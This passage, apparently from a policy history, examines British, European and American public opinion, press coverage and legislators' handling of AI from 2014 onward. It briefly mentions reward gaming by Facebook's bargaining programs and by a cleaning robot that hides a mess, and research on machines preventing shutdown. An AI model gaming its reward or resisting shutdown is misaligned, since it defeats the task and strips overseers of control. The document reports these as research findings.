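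People can sensibly want this for a machine they can't describe. Most passengers can't explain how a jet engine works, but they still want someone to inspect it. One participant in the discussions that Ipsos MORI held alongside its survey said, "I don't know how to fly an aeroplane, but I trust the pilot." Another thought a human was necessary so there would be someone to blame.

The statement also committed people to very little, because it did not mention who would do the managing, what they would forbid or what it would cost. It is hard to imagine what somebody who disagreed would be recommending. When pollsters offered a choice of policies, the consensus disappeared:

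| What should the government do about machine learning? (Great Britain, 2016) | Share |
|---|---|
| Leave development to the private sector, with rules | 37% |
| Fund further research | 34% |
| Leave development to the private sector, without rules | 12% |
| Act against it, for example by discouraging research | 8% |
| Don't know or none of these | 9% |

Ipsos MORI added the first two rows together and reported that 71% wanted the government to play some role. That figure includes people who chose research funding, which is not regulation, and people who wanted both funding and rules had to choose one. Only the first and fourth rows involve restrictions, and together they got 45%. People also disagreed about whom to hold responsible for a mistake. About a third named the organisation using the machine, a fifth the manufacturer and an eighth the government.

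In the discussion groups, people struggled to talk about regulation in general but were clear about particular cases. An Oxford group accepted that a machine might decide who gets a mortgage, as long as it told rejected applicants which criteria they had failed to meet. Pew Research Center found that Americans also had clear views on specific rules, with 87% in favour of requiring a person in the driver's seat of every driverless vehicle, ready to take over, and 85% in favour of restricting machines mainly to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. The second rule would have closed much of the software industry, which probably few of its supporters had considered.

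*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey in which Zhang and Dafoe asked Americans to rate 13 problems that AI might cause. Respondents thought the most important and most likely were surveillance, fake content online, cyber attacks and threats to data privacy, all of them near-term risks. About half had at least a fair amount of confidence in university researchers (50%) and the US military (49%) to develop AI in the public interest. They had less confidence in federal and state governments to manage the technology than in technology companies in general, and the least in Facebook. Zhang and Dafoe cited earlier studies showing that trust in institutions can shape how a new technology is regulated. A legislator who read these surveys would have found broad public support for action, but little guidance on what to do and little confidence in legislators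 to do it.

### What the newspapers printed

Of the British respondents who had heard of any use of machine learning, 75% had heard of it from newspapers, television and other mainstream media. Smaller shares named online media (34%), entertainment (21%) and people who worked in science or technology (11%). These figures are self-reported, and people may underestimate how much they learn from films.

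For a paper published in 2017, Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft searched every New York Times article from January 1986 to June 2016 for paragraphs that mentioned AI. They paid online workers to rate each paragraph as optimistic or pessimistic and to identify the hopes and fears in it. Coverage increased sharply after 2009, and it was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Fears about loss of control, ethics and jobs became more common in the later years, but so did hopes for health care and education. Fast and Horvitz treated the newspaper as a measure of public perception, although its readers were more educated than the average American.

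British news outlets got much of their material on AI from companies. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen of Oxford analysed 760 articles on AI that six British outlets published in the first eight months of 2018. Nearly 60% were about a company's products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the people and organisations quoted came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and international competition, while left-leaning outlets wrote more about bias and privacy. About 12% of the articles mentioned Elon Musk.

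The Royal Society held four workshops with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge for its 2018 report on AI narratives. Researchers, writers and others discussed how fiction and the press portrayed AI, and concluded that popular stories tended to give AI a human body and to end in either paradise or disaster. This was informed opinion, since the workshops did not measure how common such stories were. But the conclusion fits Zhang and Dafoe's finding that people recognised AI in a social robot more readily than in a search engine.

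Little of this coverage was about extinction. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched a news database for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk" and found that British newspapers had published about 200 since 2007, or roughly a dozen a year. The true number was higher, because her search missed articles that described the danger in other words, but a typical newspaper reader in 2017 would still have seen many more stories about new products.

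*Scary Robots*, a study of British attitudes, warned that misplaced hopes could lead to irresponsible use of AI, and that exaggerated fears could lead to overregulation that kept useful systems off the market. Whether either happened depends on how much governments acted on what the public read.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

The best-known warnings came within nine months of each other. On 1 May 2014 The Independent published an article by Stuart Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Prompted by *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superintelligent machine, they argued that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake. The headline named only Hawking, although Russell was the AI researcher among the four.

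In August Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he compared developing it to "summoning the demon". In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about the new software that helped him speak, and added that the simple AI of the day had proved very useful.

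In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, answered questions from Reddit users. He said he expected machines to do many jobs for people at first, which should be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people weren't concerned. Newspapers mostly reported his concern without mentioning that timescale.

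All three men were famous, and a reporter could write a story from a single sentence by any of them. The arguments behind those sentences came from Bostrom and Russell and took much longer to explain. Readers therefore learned that clever people were frightened but not why, and without the reasons they could not tell Hawking's point from the plot of a film.

### Did the warnings influence governments?

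In *Exploring expanding expertise* (2019), Vassilis Galanos used the term "expanding experts" for people with real authority in one field who use it in another. Galanos set out their press statements on AI from 2014 to 2018 in chronological order and traced their impact on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos found that AI experts were largely absent from the debate and recommended bringing them into policymaking.

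Hawking and Musk spoke about AI before governments wrote their first reports on it. It is plausible that they prompted those reports, but the order of events cannot establish this. By then, deep-learning teams had also won the ImageNet contest, and companies had spent billions on the results. AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol before the White House published its report. Officials could have been responding to any of these events.

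A government paper that gave a warning as the reason for acting would be stronger evidence. A mention is not enough, because officials often mention a claim to set it aside. Successive drafts would help if they showed that a passage on superintelligence was added after a famous person had spoken, without any specialist having asked for it. Comparing governments that had heard the same warnings would also help. The minutes of the meetings at which ministers decided to commission a report would be better still.

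The White House and House of Lords reports both concentrated on narrow AI. If Hawking's and Musk's warnings had strongly influenced the content, the reports would probably have said more about extinction. The warnings may still have helped put AI on the agenda, a weaker form of influence that is harder to rule out.

The White House and the Lords committee both consulted AI researchers, and Russell, who co-wrote the first of the famous warnings, was as well qualified as anyone in the field. Galanos's claim that experts were absent is therefore also hard to accept. The claim is more convincing for the press, where Musk appeared in one in eight British articles on AI.

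Zhang and Dafoe came closer to testing this properly, though with members of the public rather than officials. They randomly assigned some respondents to read a warning that a US-China AI arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Musk. Another group read a similar warning with a quotation from Hawking about using AI for the good of all people. Musk's version slightly reduced support for spending more on military AI, and Hawking's had no measurable effect. Brief exposure to a famous name evidently did little to change minds, but years of headlines might do more.

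Influence is easier to trace in a later case. *Talking existential risk into being* (Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen, 2024) makes much the same complaint about talk of extinction as Crawford had. It cites Britain in 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then, according to press reports, adopted their language about existential threats. But these executives ran AI companies, so they were not borrowing authority from another field.

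### Two stories from 2017

In June 2017 researchers at Facebook published a paper on programs that bargain. Two programs had to divide a few books, hats and balls, which were worth different amounts to each. The researchers first trained them on conversations between people, then had them practise against each other, with a reward for a good deal. The reward did not depend on proper English, and the programs gradually began repeating words in strings that made no sense to a human reader. The researchers wanted software that could bargain with people, so they changed the training to keep the language readable.

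At the end of July, newspapers in several countries reported that Facebook had shut down an AI after it invented its own language. Some suggested the engineers had panicked. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" and explained that changing the settings of an experiment was not the same as unplugging an AI.

Most of the coverage missed the safety lesson in the episode. As with the cleaning robot and the vase, the designers had left something they wanted out of the reward function, and the programs stopped doing it. Reporters could have used this to explain a problem that researchers were working on, but most wrote about machines conspiring instead.

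Many reports about Sophia made the opposite mistake and presented a robot's performances as conversations with a thinking machine. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company, built Sophia with a lifelike face. In October 2017 the robot appeared at the United Nations in New York. Two weeks later, at an investment conference in Riyadh, it told its interviewer on stage that he had been reading too much Elon Musk, and Saudi Arabia announced that it had made Sophia a citizen.

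Sophia's speeches were written in advance, and in unscripted conversation its software worked much like a chatbot. Ben Goertzel, the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that Sophia was not general AI. He also said that a smiling robot face made people feel that general AI might be near, which explaining his methods would not do. In January 2018 Facebook's Yann LeCun denounced the show as a fraud.

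Both stories encouraged people to believe that something like general AI already existed. But they cannot have caused the public's early forecasts. Zhang and Dafoe ran a small pilot survey on 13 and 14 July 2017, before newspapers picked up the Facebook story and before Sophia went to Riyadh. The median respondent gave human-level AI a 44% chance of arriving within ten years. A year later the figure for HLMI was 54%, but the sample and the definition had both changed, so the increase is weak evidence that the stories had any effect.

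### Opinion after ChatGPT

European interviewers repeated many of the 2017 questions in April and May 2024, about a year and a half after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025) gives the 2024 figures and how much each had changed, so the 2017 figures can be calculated from it. Britain took part only in 2017.

| Share who agreed | 2017 | 2024 |
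|---|---|---|
| Robots and AI require careful management | 88% | 84% |
| Robots and AI are good for society because they help people with jobs or daily tasks | 68% | 63% |
| Robots and AI will destroy more jobs than they create | 74% | 66% |
| The latest digital technologies have a positive effect on the economy | 75% | 62% |
| The latest digital technologies have a positive effect on society | 64% | 56% |

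Europeans had become less enthusiastic about digital technology and less afraid that it would destroy jobs. The demand for careful management had hardly changed since 2012. This time the interviewers also asked about specific workplace rules. Of those surveyed, 82% considered it important to protect workers' privacy, 74% to ban fully automated decisions and 72% to limit automated monitoring of employees. They rated each rule separately and did not have to weigh it against any drawbacks, so the figures show which rules were popular but not what people would give up for them.

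Officials could still read more into answers to the general question than respondents had expressed. The European Commission's press release, *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025), reported that 84% wanted careful management "to protect privacy and ensure transparency in the workplace", but the statement in the survey had not specified any purpose.

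Americans grew more worried about AI as they heard more about it. In a June 2025 Pew poll, 95% had heard at least a little about AI, and half were more concerned than excited about its spread in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned.

In 2024, Pew asked the American public and about 1,000 AI experts some of the same questions, which allows a more direct comparison of the two groups than any survey from 2015–2018. It found that 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

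## How much did legislators understand, and what worried them?

Unlike their voters, members of Congress could summon experts and question them in public, but they started late. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the first congressional hearing devoted to AI on 30 November 2016, seven weeks after the White House published its report on the subject. In *Rise of the Machines*, Hurd and Kelly (2018) counted only six such hearings by September 2018, three of which they had held themselves.

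### The first Senate hearing

Four witnesses appeared before Cruz's subcommittee. Eric Horvitz ran a Microsoft research laboratory, Andrew Moore was dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, Greg Brockman was a co-founder of OpenAI, and Steve Chien worked on AI for spacecraft at NASA.

In his opening statement, Senator Ted Cruz warned that ceding leadership in AI to China, Russia and others could harm national security. His office published the statement in *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*. His list of "more recent breakthroughs" started with Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which was 19 years old and relied mainly on fast search and hand-written rules. The list left out AlphaGo's victory in March 2016.

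The witnesses encouraged the worry about competition. Brockman told the senators that Chinese teams had won the top categories in that year's ImageNet contest and that South Korea had announced a billion-dollar AI fund. Moore described an international "war for talent", in which one graduate with expert training was worth $5–10 million to a company. All four wanted the government to spend more on AI research, according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). They may well have been right, but their own field stood to benefit.

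Bill Nelson, a Florida Democrat, was more concerned about jobs, and cited Elon Musk's prediction that robots could leave people dependent on the government for a living. Horvitz recommended retraining. Moore thought the worry was odd because employers couldn't find enough people with AI skills. Neither answer satisfied Nelson. He replied that truck drivers might not want to retrain for computer work, "so what are we going to do for the future?" (Riley, *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs*).

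Cruz also raised loss of control, partly as a joke. He asked when Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, would go online, and whether Musk was right about "summoning the demon". Route Fifty reported that Horvitz said nothing like Skynet was close to possible with current technology, but thought it worth asking early how to stop systems from changing their own programming. Moore called existing systems "idiot savants". According to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, the whole panel agreed that there was no imminent threat and that people should start thinking about the problem now. This roughly matched what most researchers said in the 2016 survey, though most of them considered the problem less urgent.

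### Brockman's advice

Brockman wrote in his statement that "we're moving from an era of narrow AI systems to general ones." He meant systems with many capabilities that could improvise when they ran into trouble, which is a lower standard than matching a person at everything. Moore also suggested in his written testimony that deep learning might lead from narrow to general AI. So two of the four witnesses had told the Senate that existing research might close the gap between narrow and general AI, which the White House had just called a chasm.

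Brockman wanted the government to measure this progress. People had been expecting advanced AI for decades, he wrote, and good policy depended on knowing which parts of the technology were improving and how quickly. He recommended three steps:

1. Hold public contests. In 2004 the best entrant in a Defense Department race for self-driving cars covered seven miles of a 150-mile desert course. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a harder course through streets.
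2. Monitor the field as a whole, forecast its progress and predict when important applications would arrive.
3. Meet developers regularly and tell them what officials needed to know, so that they could track it in their own work.

He also referred the senators to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. News reports of the hearing focused instead on jobs, China and research funding. Brockman had given the senators little reason to hurry, since he said general AI was "ten to a hundred years away". The low end of that range was close to what OpenAI's leaders privately told Musk the following summer, but a senator could just as easily have remembered the high end. Large language models later fit Brockman's description of a general system fairly well.

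### Musk and the governors

Musk made a much more urgent appeal on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of state governors in Rhode Island. Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk answered that AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", according to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*.

Musk gave two reasons for regulating early. First, he said that governments usually create a regulator only after years of accidents and public anger. He thought this delay was tolerable for cars, aircraft and medicines, which harm some people but not society as a whole, but too long for AI. Second, he argued that companies were racing, so any company that slowed down alone would lose to its rivals. A regulator could make them all pause until it was convinced that continuing was safe.

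The argument about racing is reasonable, but the governors were the wrong audience for it because a state that ordered its own companies to pause would mostly have helped companies elsewhere. Two governors, John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Doug Ducey of Arizona, pressed Musk for specifics, and he said that government first needed a better understanding of AI (SBS News, *Elon Musk talks cars, and humanity's fate*, 2017). Ducey also questioned the call for new rules (Higgins, *Arizona Governor Doug Ducey questions Musk over creation of new rules statement*).

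Three weeks later, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (Korosec, 2017) described a milder position from Musk, close to what Brockman had asked of the Senate. On Sandoval's actual question, Musk expected robots to do everything better than people and admitted that he wasn't sure what to do about it.

### "Rise of the Machines"

Will Hurd, a Texas Republican with a computer science degree, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, led a House subcommittee on information technology. They held three hearings on AI in early 2018 and published their paper in September. It shares its title with a *Terminator* film but never discusses loss of control. Hurd and Kelly limited their examples to narrow AI, and cited testimony from Oren Etzioni and others that more general systems were still undeveloped. They chose four problems:

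| Problem | Example they used | What they recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Estimates that automation threatened 14% of jobs in developed countries or 47% in the United States | More education and retraining |
| Privacy | The theft of about 145 million Americans' data from Equifax, a credit agency | Check whether existing privacy laws cover AI, and update them where necessary |
| Bias | ProPublica's investigation of risk scores in the courts | Make the algorithms behind important public decisions "accountable and inspectable" |
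| Malicious use | Fake videos, and stickers that make a car misread a stop sign | Prepare to limit the harm |

The legislators correctly described the stop-sign example, which came from real research. The Equifax breach was an ordinary hack that had nothing to do with AI. The legislators made a serious mistake about COMPAS, the risk score used in Florida, when they wrote that black defendants labeled high-risk had turned out not to commit another crime. Most of those defendants were rearrested. ProPublica had complained that false alarms were more common among black defendants than among white defendants.

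Hurd and Kelly also left out Northpointe's reply and Chouldechova's proof that the two sides' definitions of fairness conflict. An agency could open its algorithm to inspection, as Hurd and Kelly advised, and still not know which definition to apply.

Hurd and Kelly mainly recommended more federal money for research, to keep the United States ahead of China. Before regulating a risk, they wanted agencies to check whether existing rules already dealt with it. They also thought any new rules should wait for a widely accepted standard for measuring the safety and security of AI, whereas Brockman had wanted measurement so that government could respond as the technology improved. However, researchers had already published usable measurements for some problems, such as errors in face-analysis software.

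### "Senator, we run ads"

People who think legislators were hopelessly ignorant usually cite the testimony of Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg to the Senate and then the House in April 2018. A political consultancy, Cambridge Analytica, had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Orrin Hatch, an 84-year-old senator from Utah, asked how Facebook could sustain a business when its users didn't pay. Zuckerberg replied, "Senator, we run ads," and the clip spread worldwide. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked about "emailing" within the messaging service WhatsApp.

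The Hatch clip is poor evidence of how much legislators understood. Shortly before asking the question, Hatch had mocked people who claimed to be shocked that Facebook and Google share data with advertisers, and had pointed out that users of a free service give up something other than money in return, so he plainly knew the answer. Forty-four senators had five minutes each, and broadcasters replayed the clumsiest moments. The hearings were about privacy and social media, and a legislator who misunderstands WhatsApp can still ask a sensible question about an automated decision.

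AI did come up, mostly because Zuckerberg offered it as a remedy. He hoped that within five to ten years AI tools would be able to detect the nuances of hate speech. Few people saw his exchange with Gary Peters of Michigan, the senior Democrat at the 2016 hearing, though it was better than the famous one. Peters asked about the risks of relying on such tools, and Zuckerberg conceded that many of Facebook's systems made decisions in ways that people did not understand.

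Nobody appears to have tested members of Congress in these years the way Zhang and Dafoe tested the public. Written work such as *Rise of the Machines* is a better guide to what legislators understood than a televised exchange, because they had months and a staff to help them get it right, although the staff may have written most of it.

### Which concerns came up most

Before 2016, American, British and Canadian legislators rarely mentioned AI in their proceedings. Stanford's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* shows mentions rising steeply after that, peaking in 2018 in Britain and Canada and still rising in Congress in 2019. The number of bills, committee reports and research reports that mentioned AI was more than ten times higher in the Congress of 2017–2018 than in earlier ones.

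*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted 486 such documents from the next Congress, more than triple the number for 2017–2018. The earlier total was therefore below 162, which is small for two years' work by 535 members and their researchers, and it could include bills that mentioned AI only once.

These counts measure attention to AI in general and do not separate one worry from another. A rougher ranking comes from the occasions already described:

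| Concern | Senate hearing, 2016 | Governors, 2017 | House paper, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and skills | Pressed by Nelson and Peters | Sandoval's opening question on AI | First of the four problems |
| Foreign competition | Theme of Cruz's opening statement | Absent from the AI transcript | Has its own section, before the four problems |
| Privacy | Mentioned by Cruz | Absent from the AI transcript | Second problem |
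| Bias | Raised by Horvitz | Absent from the AI transcript | Third problem |
| Misuse and cyber attacks | Discussed | Raised by Musk | Fourth problem |
| Loss of control | Cruz's Skynet question | Raised by Musk | Absent |

Jobs were the only concern that politicians themselves raised on all three occasions. Foreign competition mattered about as much in Washington, and Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) called it the fear that loomed over the first hearing. Three occasions are a small sample, but news coverage shows a similar pattern. In the AI Index's figures for January 2017 to mid-2019, 17.7% of articles on AI also contained a word such as "jobs" or "employment", while 2.4% mentioned bias and 0.99% mentioned killer robots or autonomous weapons. The 17.7% is inflated because it would include an article about somebody's new job at Google.

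The pattern has lasted. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of debates about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that lost jobs and incomes made up 53.1% of what members said about threats, while falling behind in the AI economy made up 14.8%. The study covered only debates about work, so it cannot show whether members worried more about jobs than about privacy or extinction.

### Why jobs came first

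A legislator who worried about jobs could quote a number. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They reached the figure as follows:

1. They and a group of machine learning researchers looked at 70 occupations and judged whether computers could take over all the tasks in each.
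2. They trained a model on those judgements. Its inputs were nine measures of how much an occupation needs dexterity, creativity and social skill, which they considered hard to automate.
3. They used the model to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
4. They added up the workers in every occupation with a probability above 70%.

Frey and Osborne's result concerns what computers might become able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs. Job losses also depend on wages, laws, customers and the new work that technology creates. The result also depends on the cut-off, since it includes all of an occupation at 71% and leaves out one at 69%.

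The best-known criticism came from Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, in a 2016 paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. They objected that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and auditing clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks could do their work without teamwork or meeting people. Arntz and colleagues used surveys of what individual workers did, and estimated that 9% of American jobs were at high risk. A later OECD study put the figure at 14% across 32 countries.

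Most of the gap between 47% and 9% therefore comes from whether a study counts occupations or individual jobs. Hurd and Kelly quoted the 47% and the 14% without explaining this. They listed the 14% among evidence that AI could improve and increase jobs, although a lower estimate of losses is not evidence of gains.

White House economists handled the uncertainty better. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, their December 2016 report, gave both the 9% and 47% estimates. Using Frey and Osborne's probabilities, they calculated that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour and 4% of those paying more than $40. They thought self-driving vehicles could threaten or substantially change 2.2 to 3.1 million jobs. Three months later, the new Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that losing jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and "not even on our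 radar screen".

The attention probably had other causes besides the figure. Voters had just elected Donald Trump after a campaign in which lost jobs were a major theme, as Nelson reminded the witnesses. Every state has truck drivers, and a senator could understand their problem without knowing what a neural network was. Retraining was also a familiar and uncontroversial policy.

American unemployment fell from 7.4% in 2013 to 3.6% in 2023. Frey and Osborne did not forecast unemployment, so this does not refute them, but it does count against the alarming way people used their number. Frey and Osborne underestimated how soon machines would do some creative work, as AI researchers did in 2016.

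### What counted as AI

Hurd and Kelly defined AI as technology that "works and reacts in humanlike ways". Their main example of bias was a score that sorts defendants into ten risk levels, which does not seem to fit that definition.

Policy documents often defined AI this way. In *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020) examined 40 documents published by governments, companies and non-profit groups between 2017 and 2019. Fifteen gave no definition. Of the definitions they found, 57% compared AI with human thought or behaviour. AI researchers preferred to describe what a system does, such as reasoning correctly or reaching a set goal. In a survey of 86 researchers, 65% chose an example definition of that kind.

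Krafft and colleagues also asked 98 researchers whether particular products were AI. Of these, 80% said automatic licence-plate readers were, and 74% said the same of software that compares faces with police booking photographs. In earlier research in Seattle, city employees had not thought of either as AI. If a city passed a law requiring its departments to report every AI system they use, those employees could leave out both in good faith, and the law would miss technology that police were using on residents.

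A functional definition avoids this. Krafft and colleagues favoured the OECD's, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. But it can be too broad, since a thermostat decides when to turn on the heating and a spreadsheet can recommend which bill to pay first. A legislature can also avoid defining AI by writing its law around a type of decision, such as bail or school placement.

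Krafft and colleagues feared that defining AI by comparison with humans would shift policymakers' attention from existing machines to hypothetical ones. This did not happen in *Rise of the Machines* or in the House of Lords report, which also defined AI by reference to human intelligence but dealt mainly with narrow AI. Experts used such definitions too, so using them was not a sign of ignorance. In *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2016) gave the senators a definition from the field's founders, who wanted machines to solve "the kinds of problems now reserved for humans".

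### Who could check the answers?

Members of Congress had few experts of their own to consult when Zuckerberg promised software that would understand hate speech, or when Brockman said ten to a hundred years. Congress had created the Office of Technology Assessment for this purpose in 1972. Its staff, about 140 people near the end, wrote some 750 reports on subjects from acid rain to computer security. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped its funding, about $22 million a year, as part of a drive to cut spending. Critics had complained that its studies took too long to help with votes. The British Parliament kept its own, smaller science office, founded in 1989.

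Congress still had general researchers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018) reported that the military was already using algorithms in Iraq and Syria to identify targets faster. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, published an assessment of AI in March 2018, and Hurd and Kelly drew on it. A member who read both would have been reasonably well informed about how AI was being used. But neither office had the kind of programme Brockman had proposed for tracking and forecasting the field.

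Members relied on witnesses for anything newer, and many of them worked for companies that Congress might regulate. Hurd and Kelly's witnesses included executives from the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel and the head of a technology trade association. Concern about industry influence persisted after ChatGPT's release. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony by 21 people at six Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024 to examine how much industry influenced legislators' beliefs about AI.

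## Why did the American and British governments decide not to regulate AI as such?

White House officials and select committees in the British Parliament had months to consider AI, while senators questioning a witness had a few minutes each. On 12 October 2016, the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* and a House of Commons committee published a report on robotics and AI. A House of Lords committee published its report in April 2018. All three had heard the warnings about superintelligence, but none recommended a general law on AI.

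| Report | View of general AI | View of a general law | What it proposed instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, October 2016 | At least decades away | Adapt the rules for each product | Research, expert staff and a watch for milestones |
| House of Commons, October 2016 | Not yet developed, with experts divided on when or whether it would be | Too soon | A standing commission on AI |
| House of Lords, April 2018 | Little to no progress | Inappropriate at that stage | A code of principles, with existing regulators in charge |

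### Rules for products

The National Science and Technology Council set up a subcommittee on machine learning and AI in May 2016. By early July the White House science office had held five public workshops with universities and other partners, and more than 2,000 people had attended in person. The Pittsburgh workshop was about safety and control. Dario Amodei spoke there about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and officials later copied the paper's list of five problems into their report.

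The office also asked for written comments and received 161. Officials found that respondents generally agreed that broad regulation of AI research or practice would be unwise for the time being. The comments that MIRI reproduced show much less agreement about the long term. Manuel Beltran of Boeing wrote that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, told officials not to discuss AI in alarming terms when nobody could quantify the risk. The respondents were not a fair sample of expert opinion, because they had chosen to write in and some worked for companies that a law would have affected.

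Officials preferred to regulate products that contained AI, in three steps:

1. Compare the risks that AI adds to a product with the risks it removes.
2. Check whether the existing rules for that product already deal with the risk.
3. If they don't, adapt them, and look for ways to lower the cost to innovators without making the product less safe.

For example, a rule that took effect in August 2016 allowed commercial drones under 55 pounds to fly in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and not over people. These limits applied whether or not the drone used AI, and the aviation regulator planned to relax them as evidence of safety accumulated.

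Regulators could also compare self-driving cars with human drivers, whereas nobody had a comparable figure for a system with no particular use. Human drivers in the United States caused about one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe. That test was demanding, but everyone could agree on what it measured.

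None of the 23 recommendations proposed a law on AI in general. One of the firmest was that agencies helping states and cities pay for automated decision systems should review the terms of their grants, so that recipients could spend federal money only on products that were transparent enough and came with evidence of fairness.

### The case for setting long-term risk aside

The officials did discuss superintelligence. They described the fear that machines could take control and leave humanity "extinct at worst", then concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Their reasoning was as follows:

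1. General AI is at least decades away.
2. The best way to prepare for speculative risks is to tackle the milder ones that already exist, in security, privacy and safety, while paying for research on longer-term ones.
3. In the near to medium term, the right policies are therefore almost the same whether or not the fears are justified.
4. So the government can choose its policies without first deciding whether the fears are justified.

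This is a better argument than dismissing superintelligence as science fiction, because it could hold even if Bostrom was right. If the same policy is best whether or not he was right, governments can choose it without estimating the odds.

The weak point is the word "almost". Suppose an extra precaution, such as making developers report their largest experiments, costs 1 unit whether or not the fears are justified, and prevents 200 units of harm if they are. If the chance that they are justified is *p*, the precaution is worth 200*p* − 1 on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but a single precaution like this is enough to make the best policy depend on *p*. The officials didn't list the policies they had compared, so their readers could not check whether such a precaution existed.

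President Barack Obama reasoned in much the same way in an interview with Wired that autumn. As MIRI reported, he thought general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats. He saw some prudence in watching for benchmarks that would show it was approaching, but said that if it was three or five decades off, a later generation would see it coming and work out what to do. He joked that somebody should stand near the power cord in case a machine threatened to get out of hand, though researchers had published two papers that year on why a machine might prevent people from switching it off. He also thought government should regulate lightly while a technology was young and get more involved as it matured.

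### Was there time?

In a covering letter, Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer called it very unlikely that machines would match people's general intelligence within 20 years, or by 2036. But their report cited a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which half of the respondents gave at least an even chance of human-level AI by 2040. That estimate is hard to reconcile with calling it very unlikely by 2036.

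The officials had some reason to discount the survey. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took 40. One review covered 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI about 20 years away. However, the officials also cited a study of general technology forecasts, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin flip. That is as much a reason to doubt anyone who is sure the technology is far off as anyone who is sure it is near.

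Waiting to regulate is also safer if there will be a warning. When officials asked researchers what signs to look for, they got three kinds of answer: transfer learning; a system that could handle broad, loosely defined work, such as a robot that did all the routine housework as well as a person; and a single method that could do jobs for which engineers had previously needed several. The officials recommended that their subcommittee track such milestones and report to senior leaders, that the government watch progress abroad, and that companies warn the government when a milestone was close. The companies' warnings would be voluntary, and the officials noted that competition could make laboratories more secretive.

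The signs did not appear together. By the early 2020s researchers were using transformers for text, images and protein structure, a large step towards the single method, but no robot could clean a house as well as a person. A government that watched only for the robot would have overestimated how much time it had. The monitoring also had to be sustained, but the administration that proposed it left office 100 days after the report came out.

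### Did work on present harms build the capacity?

Work on present AI problems plausibly did help prepare for some later ones. A cleaning robot that hides a mess instead of cleaning it fails in the same kind of way as a much more capable machine that exploits a flaw in its goal, so research on one can help with the other. A regulator that hires engineers to assess self-driving cars can also consult them about the next technology. The officials wanted such experts at senior level in every agency that dealt with AI, but acknowledged that agencies were starting from very different positions. The National Institutes of Health had a research budget of more than $30 billion, while the Department of Labor, which would have to deal with lost jobs, had $14 million.

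Other skills carry over less well. At the Pittsburgh workshop, Andrew Moore of Carnegie Mellon said that AI was so opaque that the best protection was to list many bad outcomes and test for each one. In his comment to the White House, Andrew Critch of MIRI wrote that machine learning researchers had advanced quickly by building things and seeing what happened, but that nobody should approach the final development of a superintelligent machine that way. Tests for known failures work well for cars, which a regulator can recall if an unexpected failure turns up, but they would not be enough for AI if the first serious failure was both unlisted and irreversible.

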